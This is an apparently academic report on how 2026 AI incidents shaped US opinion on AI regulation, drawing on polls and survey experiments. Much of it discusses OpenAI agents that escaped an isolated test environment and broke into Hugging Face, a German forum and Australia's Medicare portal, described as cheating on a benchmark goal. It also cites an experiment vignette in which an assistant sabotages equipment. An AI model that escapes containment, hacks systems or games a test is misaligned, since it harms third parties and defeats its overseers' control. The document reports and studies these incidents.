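State attorneys general are now connecting harm to children with wider complaints about AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The complaints also cover dangerous medical advice, delusions, poor tax advice, and "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Lawsuits from nine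 attorneys general are a strong elite cue, and could lead people to see a chatbot that harms a teenager and an agent that escapes its makers' control as the same problem. The polls on chatbots and minors did not measure whether voters make this connection.

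## The escaped OpenAI agents of 2026

The robocall, the sexual deepfakes and the chatbot deaths all involved products that anyone could use. The incidents of summer 2026 involved frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, and the best-known incident began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. Labels on political ads and age limits on chatbots don't stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test, so people alarmed by the news had more reason than before to want AI development itself slowed. Several pollsters also asked the same questions before and after at least part of the news, which nobody did for the robocall.

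### What the public learned, and when

As with the chatbot lawsuits, the dates of disclosure matter more here than the dates of the incidents. In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems and run the whole attack by itself. Its cofounder, Clement Delangue, suspected that the agent came from a leading AI lab. On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), OpenAI had been testing some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The agent escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to meet the goal of the test. The next day, national television news sites covered the story, including ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

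Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, immediately called for mandatory independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. The first two are targeted rules because they give AI companies specific duties, but by September he was also sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence.

Opponents of the AI race were already organized before OpenAI's announcement. A photograph in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) shows demonstrators at a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on July 11, ten days earlier.

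News reports became much more frequent in September. On September 7, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another incident that OpenAI had been slow to disclose. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

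On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. It took the four biggest labs nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). President Trump responded that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

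On September 23, US time, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare Statistics Portal in June. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Albanese did not believe at that stage that it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). Emails and texts later revealed that there had also been delays and worry in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

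The July disclosure comes fairly close to Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and most officials seem to have learned of it at the same time as the public. But the incident harmed a technology company, and no one could identify an injured person. The Medicare breach fits the definition less well because the public didn't hear of it for three months.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

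Many news reports described the agent as "rogue", a word that suggests a machine with aims of its own. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, argues that the models were cheating on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, and that nobody had told them not to. OpenAI's account partly supports this, because it describes an agent trying to satisfy its testing goal. People who object to "rogue" also worry that the word excuses the company by making the incident look like bad luck, when the engineers may have been careless in not foreseeing how the agent would do what they asked.

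Nobody asked the agent to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had tried to keep it off the internet. That makes the break-in a loss-of-control incident, which doesn't require a motive. An agent that does damage while pursuing an ordinary goal is arguably more worrying than one with hostile aims, because a company can't prevent the damage just by choosing harmless goals.

The choice of word could affect which law people want. People who picture a machine turning on its makers may want the makers to stop, while those who picture a badly run test may want inspectors and fines. The security experts Reuters interviewed in July leaned toward seeing a badly run test. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, expected more such breaches and wanted labs and government evaluators to get better at containing agents, monitoring them and warning the companies they harm. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the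 security company Tolmo, said Tolmo's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If Suiche is right, slowing down the frontier labs would leave much of the danger in place.

### Attention rose more than opinion

The most alarming headline was Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), which reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from September 17 to 20. In the poll, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was the same size, Franklin's formula for the difference between two polls gives a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Even if the August poll had interviewed 4,000 people, the margin would be 3.1 points, still larger than the rise. The "new high" was also the highest figure in a series that had started only in March.

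The rise may still be real, but it is small given how far the figure could have risen. Only 11% said AI was having a positive impact, and half the sample was unsure or didn't answer, so there was no ceiling effect like the one that hid any reaction to Grok.

Quinnipiac's question about good and harm in day-to-day life has a better baseline, since the March poll came before any of these incidents. In March 55% chose harm, and in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53% did. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the true change was probably between a fall of 6.4 points and a rise of 2.4, so a large general backlash is very unlikely. However, an agent that breaks into a software company doesn't affect most people's daily lives, so a person could be newly afraid of frontier models and still give the same answer.

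*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, shows the clearest movement in public opinion. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025. Respondents also picked the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October.

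The margins in the table assume 1,277 people in each Reuters/Ipsos poll and 1,000 in each of the others, and they ignore weighting.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | +3 | 3.8 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 | 4.4 |
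| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | +6 | 4.2 |
| Navigator Research: AI among top five issues | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August) | +4 | 2.5 |
| Navigator Research: AI among top five issues | 11% (August) | 16% (September) | +5 | 3.0 |
| Navigator Research: AI among top five issues | 16% (September) | 21% (October) | +5 | 3.4 |

All of Navigator's changes would remain outside the margin of error if weighting raised the variance by half. The rise in support for regulation is more sensitive to sample size, and would fall within the margin if each poll had fewer than about 500 people. The rise in salience from August to October would stay outside the margin under any plausible assumption, because it could be chance only if Navigator had interviewed about 100 people each time.

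The number of people who put AI among their top issues tripled in ten months, while the number who wanted more regulation grew by a tenth. The theory of focusing events predicts roughly this pattern. Most people who came to care about AI in the autumn probably already wanted stricter rules, since 60% of the public did in December. Respondents could pick only five issues from the list, so AI could rise only by displacing another issue. It still ranked far below inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%), and was about level with crime and taxes.

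### July or September

The timing of the rise in salience suggests that OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in didn't cause it alone. Navigator's August figure was only 4 points above December's, and AI then gained 5 points in each of the next two months. If the break-in alone had been enough, more of the rise should have shown up in August.

The September news is a better match. It included more incidents, a researcher's resignation, and rival companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Reuters reported that 69% of Americans had followed the news about these calls, so most people had at least heard an elite cue about AI. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because the break-in had given the warnings an example, and Amodei's talk of agent swarms would have seemed much less plausible in June.

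August is also a poor baseline for measuring how the July disclosure affected opinion. Some of the people Reuters/Ipsos interviewed that month had already heard about Hugging Face, so the 36% includes any reaction they had. The September poll can show only the effect of later news. It ended three days before Albanese spoke, so the Medicare breach can't have influenced it. Among the tracking questions, only Navigator's October reading clearly came after the Medicare news, but Navigator polls Americans, whose answers are a poor guide to how Australians felt about a break-in at one of their own government's websites.

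A Rutgers survey may allow a sharper test of the July disclosure, because OpenAI made its announcement midway through the interviews, which ran from July 5 to August 1. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 57% took place before July 21. The published figures combine the Americans interviewed before and after the announcement. Comparing the two groups, a design that Muñoz and colleagues describe, could show whether anger, worry or support for strict regulation jumped within days, if the two groups were otherwise alike.

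### Slow down, but don't stop

Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and less than three weeks after AI industry leaders asked for a slower pace, Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose among four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, 47% wanted them to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. Stopping development was the closest option to a sweeping restriction, though it would end once the systems could be evaluated.

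CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from mid-September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. It found optimism about what AI could do for science as well. Navigator's respondents were also most hopeful about health and science, which half of them chose as one of their two main sources of hope. People who expect AI to help cure diseases have something to lose from a halt, so Downs's account suggests they would not support one.

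Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards was far more popular than having them stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported this targeted rule "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Since only 30% wanted companies to stop, at least 56% supported the standards without wanting a stop. When Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, with three choices each, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

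Support for regulation was also strong among the people who would notice a restriction first. Among frequent users of AI, 62% wanted more regulation, only 4 points below the public as a whole. So did 57% of those who told Navigator they loved the technology. However, people can support more regulation without agreeing to give up a product, so these answers don't show that heavy users would accept a halt.

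These preferences mostly predate the summer. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should take their time and get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In the Quinnipiac poll, a combined 77% wanted to slow down or stop. The questions are so different that the match is a coincidence, but the figures do not suggest a surge.

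Support for a full stop appears to have collapsed between two polls that asked different questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. A year later, 30% chose a similar option in Quinnipiac's poll. The institute measured whether people supported a pause, while Quinnipiac made them choose between stopping and slowing down. Many people who support a pause will choose a slowdown if offered one. If Quinnipiac had asked only about stopping, it might well have found a majority, and a campaigner could have reported that the escaped agents turned the public against AI development.

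Support for slowing AI development is also hard to compare across polls. In March, 66% agreed in an Ipsos poll that AI development needed to slow down. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing it would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. The lower September figure doesn't show that the incidents reduced support for a slowdown. The March poll asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to inflate support, and almost a third of the September respondents took neither side.

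### People and machines as the source of harm

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after a summer of agents acting on their own, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. There are no earlier results for this question, so the share choosing agents could have risen a lot since the spring or not at all.

People could give this answer without dismissing the agents. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Someone can worry about both criminals using AI and runaway programs but find the criminals easier to imagine. After three years of fake nudes, scams and election deepfakes, there have been many more examples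 of misuse, and Tversky and Kahneman's availability effect would make the harm with more examples seem more likely.

The difference matters to lawmakers because the two fears lead to different remedies. Laws against misuse punish the person who made the picture or placed the call, but they don't help when an agent leaves a test that nobody meant it to leave. Safety standards for developers can cover both dangers, which may help explain why 86% supported them. The two fears are also easily combined. The most common choice on Navigator's list of concerns, which 44% put in their top two, was a single item covering cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity.

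### Why 64% in September is not a trend

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, beginning the day after the Medicare news reached Americans, and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63% had said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), and a YouGov poll in May put the share at 71%. The September share was one percentage point above Pew's and seven below YouGov's, so the apparent effect of the incidents depends on which earlier poll is used for comparison.

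Neither comparison works, mainly because the answer options differed. Pew's respondents could say they weren't sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of them.

| Answer | Pew Research Center, February | Labow (AP-NORC), September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | not shown |

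Excluding Pew's "not sure" group, 75% of respondents thought AI was moving too quickly in February, compared with 65% in AP-NORC's September poll. It is more likely that people without a firm opinion say "about right" when they can't say "not sure" than that concern fell by 10 points during such an alarming period. AP-NORC also asked about AI in the United States, which may have made respondents think of competition with China.

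The CNN poll published on September 24 needs even more caution. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90% were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew had found 52% in June, and a real 38-point jump in three months would have shown up in other surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that 37% of Pew's respondents were as excited as they were concerned. Adding them to the 52% gives 89%, so CNN's 90% may include people with that view. CNN also found that 80% had negative feelings about the quick pace of development, which is easier to reconcile with the other surveys.

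### Other reasons to worry about AI that autumn

A person who put AI among the top five issues in October might never have heard of Hugging Face and might have had another reason for concern, most obviously jobs. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose in a year from 62% to 75% among those under 30 and from 75% to 84% among those aged 45 to 59. In the AP-NORC poll, around eight in ten people wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026) that job losses, including his own, were his main concern. He then brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. A poll that recorded only that Theusch was worried about AI would not show which of these worries explained his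 answer.

People who worry about money in general also tend to worry about AI. In Navigator's poll, 49% of people who were anxious about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who were confident. This is a correlation, and some people may just be pessimistic about everything they are asked. But a bad month for the economy could raise anxiety about AI without any news about agents.

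Data centers, which house the computers that run AI, upset people for more local reasons, such as electricity use, water use and noise. In July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a moratorium on large new data centers. In the week of the CNN poll, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused permits while the state studied their effect on its power grid and water supply. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). Halting data centers would slow AI as surely as a law about models would, but a voter can support a halt just because of concern about electricity bills.

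The midterm campaign then brought all of this to the attention of people who don't follow technology news. Data centers became an issue in major races, according to the Associated Press, while Navigator was recording its steepest rises. A White House accord with AI companies at the end of September added to the coverage. Campaigns draw attention to whatever candidates argue about, and the rise from 11% to 21% happened in the three months before the vote.

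Cues from political leaders probably affected the two parties differently. Trump opposed a slowdown because he said it would give China an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. These gaps of 22 and 24 points are much wider than the 5-point gap on strict regulation that Rutgers found in the summer. The questions differ, so the wider gaps don't prove that the parties moved apart. But they suggest that the president's supporters were less alarmed about pace and danger than about particular failings, since the parties largely agreed in the AP-NORC poll that AI must stay under human control.

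Even so, more than half of Republicans disagreed with Trump about the pace. Only 31% of all adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. People who trust neither party on AI may pay more attention to people outside the parties.

It is less obvious why they would listen to Amodei and Altman, since cues usually work best when people trust the source, and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still believe a warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest, because they see no reason for the speaker to make it up. A cynical listener could see one, however, because a pause that everyone observes would protect the companies already in front. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted within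 days that the agreement would be harder to carry out than to reach.

### After October

If Downs is right, AI should slip down the list of top issues once the election is over and the disclosures become routine. The Navigator, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos tracking polls end in early October, when attention was still rising, which is too early to test this. The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll later that month found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. In November, Roser compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. However, those surveys worded their questions differently, and the earlier polls had already found more negative than positive views before the summer.

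The easiest way to see whether the change lasts would be to ask Navigator's two questions again during a month with no election or new escape. If the 21% falls back toward 11% while the 66% holds, that would mean people have kept their opinion but think about it less.

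## Experiments that show people stories of AI harm

In the autumn of 2026, Americans heard about escaped agents, job losses, data centers and an election campaign all at once, and polls can't separate their effects. An experiment can test one kind of news at a time. Researchers randomly assign some people to read about an AI harm and others to read nothing or something harmless, then ask everyone the same questions. Both groups have lived through the same events and should contain much the same mix of people, so if those who read about the harm are clearly more in favor of regulation, the story caused the difference.

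These experiments sacrifice some realism, because participants usually read one short text and answer questions a few minutes later. A real incident can stay in the news for weeks while friends argue about it and politicians explain it, so an experiment may understate its effect. An experiment may also overstate the effect, because participants have to read a story that many would otherwise have skipped, and any change in their views may be gone within days.

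Experiments are especially useful for finding out how far a reaction spreads. Someone who reads about a deepfake may think worse of deepfakes only, or of AI in general. A reaction limited to one use of AI should at most increase support for a targeted rule, while a broader reaction could also increase support for sweeping restrictions.

### Extinction headlines and present-day harms

Critics say that warnings about AI causing human extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and sexual deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first took place on February 1, 2024, eleven days after the Biden robocall, and the others followed in May and June. All the participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second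 experiment.

Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and benefits, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

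On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise could be due to chance after correcting for the number of effects tested. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

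Only the second experiment showed any sign that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. The headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance.

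Worrying about one danger from AI therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about others, and alarm about escaped agents need not weaken support for laws against deepfakes. But legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the result leaves open whether extinction warnings divert funding and regulators' attention.

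It also doesn't show whether frightened people want new laws, because the main article gives no results for the second experiment's questions about support for AI policies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI have increased public interest in regulating it. Like the polls, that argument is weakened by the lack of a comparison group.

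### From beliefs to support for laws

Other researchers have measured support for regulation directly. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment with two mock news articles of just over 400 words each. One described how AI could benefit health, jobs, safety and education. The other covered the same topics but warned of job losses, errors and surveillance. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else.

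On a seven-point scale, the warnings lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points and did not reduce support for regulation. People can apparently become more supportive of AI without wanting less regulation, which fits Navigator's finding that most people who love the technology want more regulation.

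The 0.67 estimate warrants caution. For both articles, the published effects on support for AI development are identical to those on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which could be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply that filter to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. Lower support for development also doesn't necessarily mean support for a ban, since a person may have moved only from strong to mild support for development.

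The mock article also combined many harms, so it can't show how far the reaction to any one of them spreads. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) focused on one harm, AI's electricity use, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They divided 2,142 Americans among a control group and four groups that each read a short text. Two texts warned that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. The other two described how AI could save energy in buildings. One text of each kind cited a scientist or scientific study and the other cited a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

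Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The warnings lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of 41.7 in the control group. Of the two positive texts, only the version that cited a news article significantly lowered support for regulation, by 6.0 points. The paper's abstract reports that the positive texts lowered support, but the drop for both texts combined was 4.2 points and not statistically significant.

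Even the 5.4-point rise is only borderline statistically significant. Its p-value, the probability of a rise at least this large if the text had no effect, was 0.027 in a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but a two-sided test would give 0.054, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

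The effects in the two experiments are similar in size. The 0.21-point rise is 3.5% of the length of a seven-point scale, and the 5.4-point rise is 2.7% of the length of Brodeur and colleagues' scale. A single text seems to make people only slightly more favorable to regulation, even when it changes their beliefs about AI a lot.

Unlike the previous two experiments, an experiment on American election campaigns measured support for a ban. Deceptive use of AI by a political party increased support for stricter AI regulation, including an outright ban on AI development. The party's favorability did not fall significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents. People apparently blamed the technology more than the politicians who used it. None of the polls taken after the Biden robocall included a question about stopping AI development, so they could have missed a similar reaction.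 This result is the best experimental evidence that a misuse incident can increase support for a sweeping restriction.

### Whether one system's failure counts against the others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examines why blame might spread. In one experiment, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of state-funded care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

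Two more experiments with different stories, one on people who worked or had trained in technology, found almost the same gap of half a point, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person). A further experiment, with 502 people, suggests that the gap arises partly because participants thought algorithms resembled one another more than human officials do. This belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Knowing more about AI didn't reduce the gap, but it disappeared when the researchers told people that the algorithms doing such work differed from one another.

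After a scandal, a company may be able to protect itself by persuading people that its product is unlike the one that failed, which would tend to keep the reaction narrow. The experiments can't show whether a named victim has more influence than a statistic, because everyone in the first experiment read about Dobbs. They also tested only whether reactions to one benefits algorithm carried over to another, not to a different kind of AI.

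In the second experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 684 Americans read a longer story about an office assistant called Ezal. In one version, Ezal installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, Ezal installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Some participants read that Ezal was an AI and others that Ezal was human. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a loss-of-control incident, because nobody told Ezal to do the damage.

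Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how prone Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to immoral acts. When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage raised the rating of Ezal by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10 points. When Ezal was human, the rating of humans in general hardly changed (4.15 after the sabotage and 4.05 without it).

People do generalize about humans when the category is narrow. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, sabotage by one human assistant counted against human assistants about as much as sabotage by one chatbot counted against chatbots. "AI" is unusual because people treat a very broad category as if it were narrow. A benefits algorithm, an undressing tool and a frontier model have little in common, but a person who thinks of them all as AI may hold the failure of one against the others.

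In the table, "direct change" means a change in the belief the text was mainly about, and "wider change" means a change in a belief the text did not directly address.

| Experiment | Direct change | Wider change |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 (1 to 5) | AI can cause existential harm: +0.28 | AI can cause immediate harm: +0.18 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 (1 to 5) | AI can cause existential harm: +0.25 | AI can cause immediate harm: +0.12, could be chance |
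| Brodeur and colleagues, warnings (−100 to 100) | AI is good for the environment: −29.4 | AI is good for humanity: −10.5 |
| Manoli and colleagues, second experiment (1 to 7) | Ezal is prone to immoral acts: +2.79 | AIs in general are prone to immoral acts: +1.10 |

In the last two rows, the wider change is a little over a third of the direct one. The electricity result may overstate how far the effect spreads, because the warnings were about AI technologies in general while the positive texts were about buildings. The warnings also made people expect to use chatbots less, but had no significant effect on their preference for AI-enabled thermostats, fridges, washing machines or security cameras.

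Manoli and colleagues did not ask about laws, and people can think worse of AIs without supporting restrictions on them. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants rated AIs in general 3.61 on average, lower than people who had read about a human Ezal rated humans in general. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more people feared humans using AI than AI agents acting by themselves.

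### Fear of AI and support for bans

A survey conducted before any of these incidents seems to provide the missing evidence linking fear of AI to support for sweeping restrictions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers collected from 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent personally. They used three statements to measure support for slowing AI down and another three to measure support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it and on sentient AI.

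People who perceived more risk were more likely to support both slowing AI and the bans. With trust, politics and demographics held constant, each standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for the bans. On the survey's seven-point scales, people who scored one point higher on risk scored about half a point higher on slowing AI and 0.6 points higher on the bans.

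These coefficients compare different people at one time, whereas an incident would have to change the same person's mind. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test cause and effect with these data. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason, such as a threatened job, may both call it dangerous and want it banned. Someone who already favors a ban may agree that AI is dangerous because that justifies the ban. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will also score high on both risk and restrictions, because agreeing with nearly any of the statements raised the score. The slowdown measure included one reverse-worded statement to offset this, but the ban measure had none, so this tendency may explain part of the ban measure's larger coefficient.

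Even if the link were entirely causal, an incident would have to raise perceived risk a great deal to have much effect on support for bans. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in perceived risk and $\Delta B$ the change in support for bans, both in standard deviations:

$$\Delta B = 0.59 \times \Delta R$$

If an incident raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, support for bans would rise by 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. Support for slowing AI would rise by about 0.15 points.

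People who fear one AI harm also tend to fear others, so researchers can easily mistake general worry for fear that has spread from one harm to another. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a German survey from June 2023 to estimate that people who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation had a 55.8% probability of fearing that it would become uncontrollable. One fear may have led to the other, or both may come from a general unease about technology.

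Fear of catastrophe may hardly matter to public support for some AI policies. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), persuasion research by the consultancy Engagious, found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. One of the six, giving citizens a say over data centers, is much narrower than a ban on advanced AI. Perhaps people will support a ban only if they are frightened, but can favor narrower measures for everyday reasons.

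Engagious used dial tests, in which people continuously rate a message as they hear it. In the first round, warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. After the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became known, the researchers added it to the script for the second round. This is a sensible way to improve a message, but to measure the effect of the break-in, they would have to randomly assign people to hear a script with or without it.

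### An experiment that would settle more

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people a story of AI harm, asks them about both a rule against that particular harm and a sweeping restriction, and compares how much support for each changes. The campaign experiment comes closest, but it asked about "stricter AI regulation", which could mean almost any law, including many unrelated to election fakes.

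An experiment could use four short news reports to test whether a story about one AI harm raises support for restricting AI more broadly. The first would describe a student who used AI to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, and the second a student who made them by hand with ordinary photo software. The third would describe an AI agent that broke out of a test, and the fourth a harmless new use of AI. Participants would then rate their support for a ban on tools for making fake nudes, mandatory safety standards for AI developers, and a ban on building more powerful AI systems. If the AI deepfake report raised support only for the ban on fake-nude tools, the reaction would be limited to that use. If it also raised support for the ban on more powerful systems, and did so more than the report about pictures made by hand, the reaction would have spread because the student used AI.

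Ceiling effects would complicate the comparison, because support for outlawing tools that make fake nudes is already so high that support for the sweeping restriction could rise more, even if the story made people angrier about deepfakes than about anything else. One solution is to make people choose between policies. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 66% chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems, and 21% chose the ban. Neither share is close to 0% or 100%, so a story about an escaped agent could move people in either direction.

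A more flexible method is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical laws whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the opposite. This preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, which suggests that people apply a general attitude to AI rather than judge each use separately. Participants read a balanced account of risks and benefits before each set of choices, but they did not read about an incident first. A researcher could add the law's breadth as a feature and give half the participants a harm story first.

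The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose that it should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 26% in the share who choose the ban. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two shares, the number of people needed to read each report is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The numerator is 7.84 × (0.166 + 0.192), or 2.81, and dividing it by 0.0025 gives about 1,120 people per report. Four reports would take about 4,500 people, slightly fewer than the 4,800 Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

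## Nuclear accidents, a self-driving car death and mass shootings

The AI polls of autumn 2026 end too soon to show whether the shift in opinion lasted, and most experiments measure reactions within minutes. Pollsters followed some older shocks for much longer, with data from before and after two nuclear accidents, a death caused by a self-driving car and a long series of mass shootings. Governments have also had years to respond to each.

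### Three Mile Island

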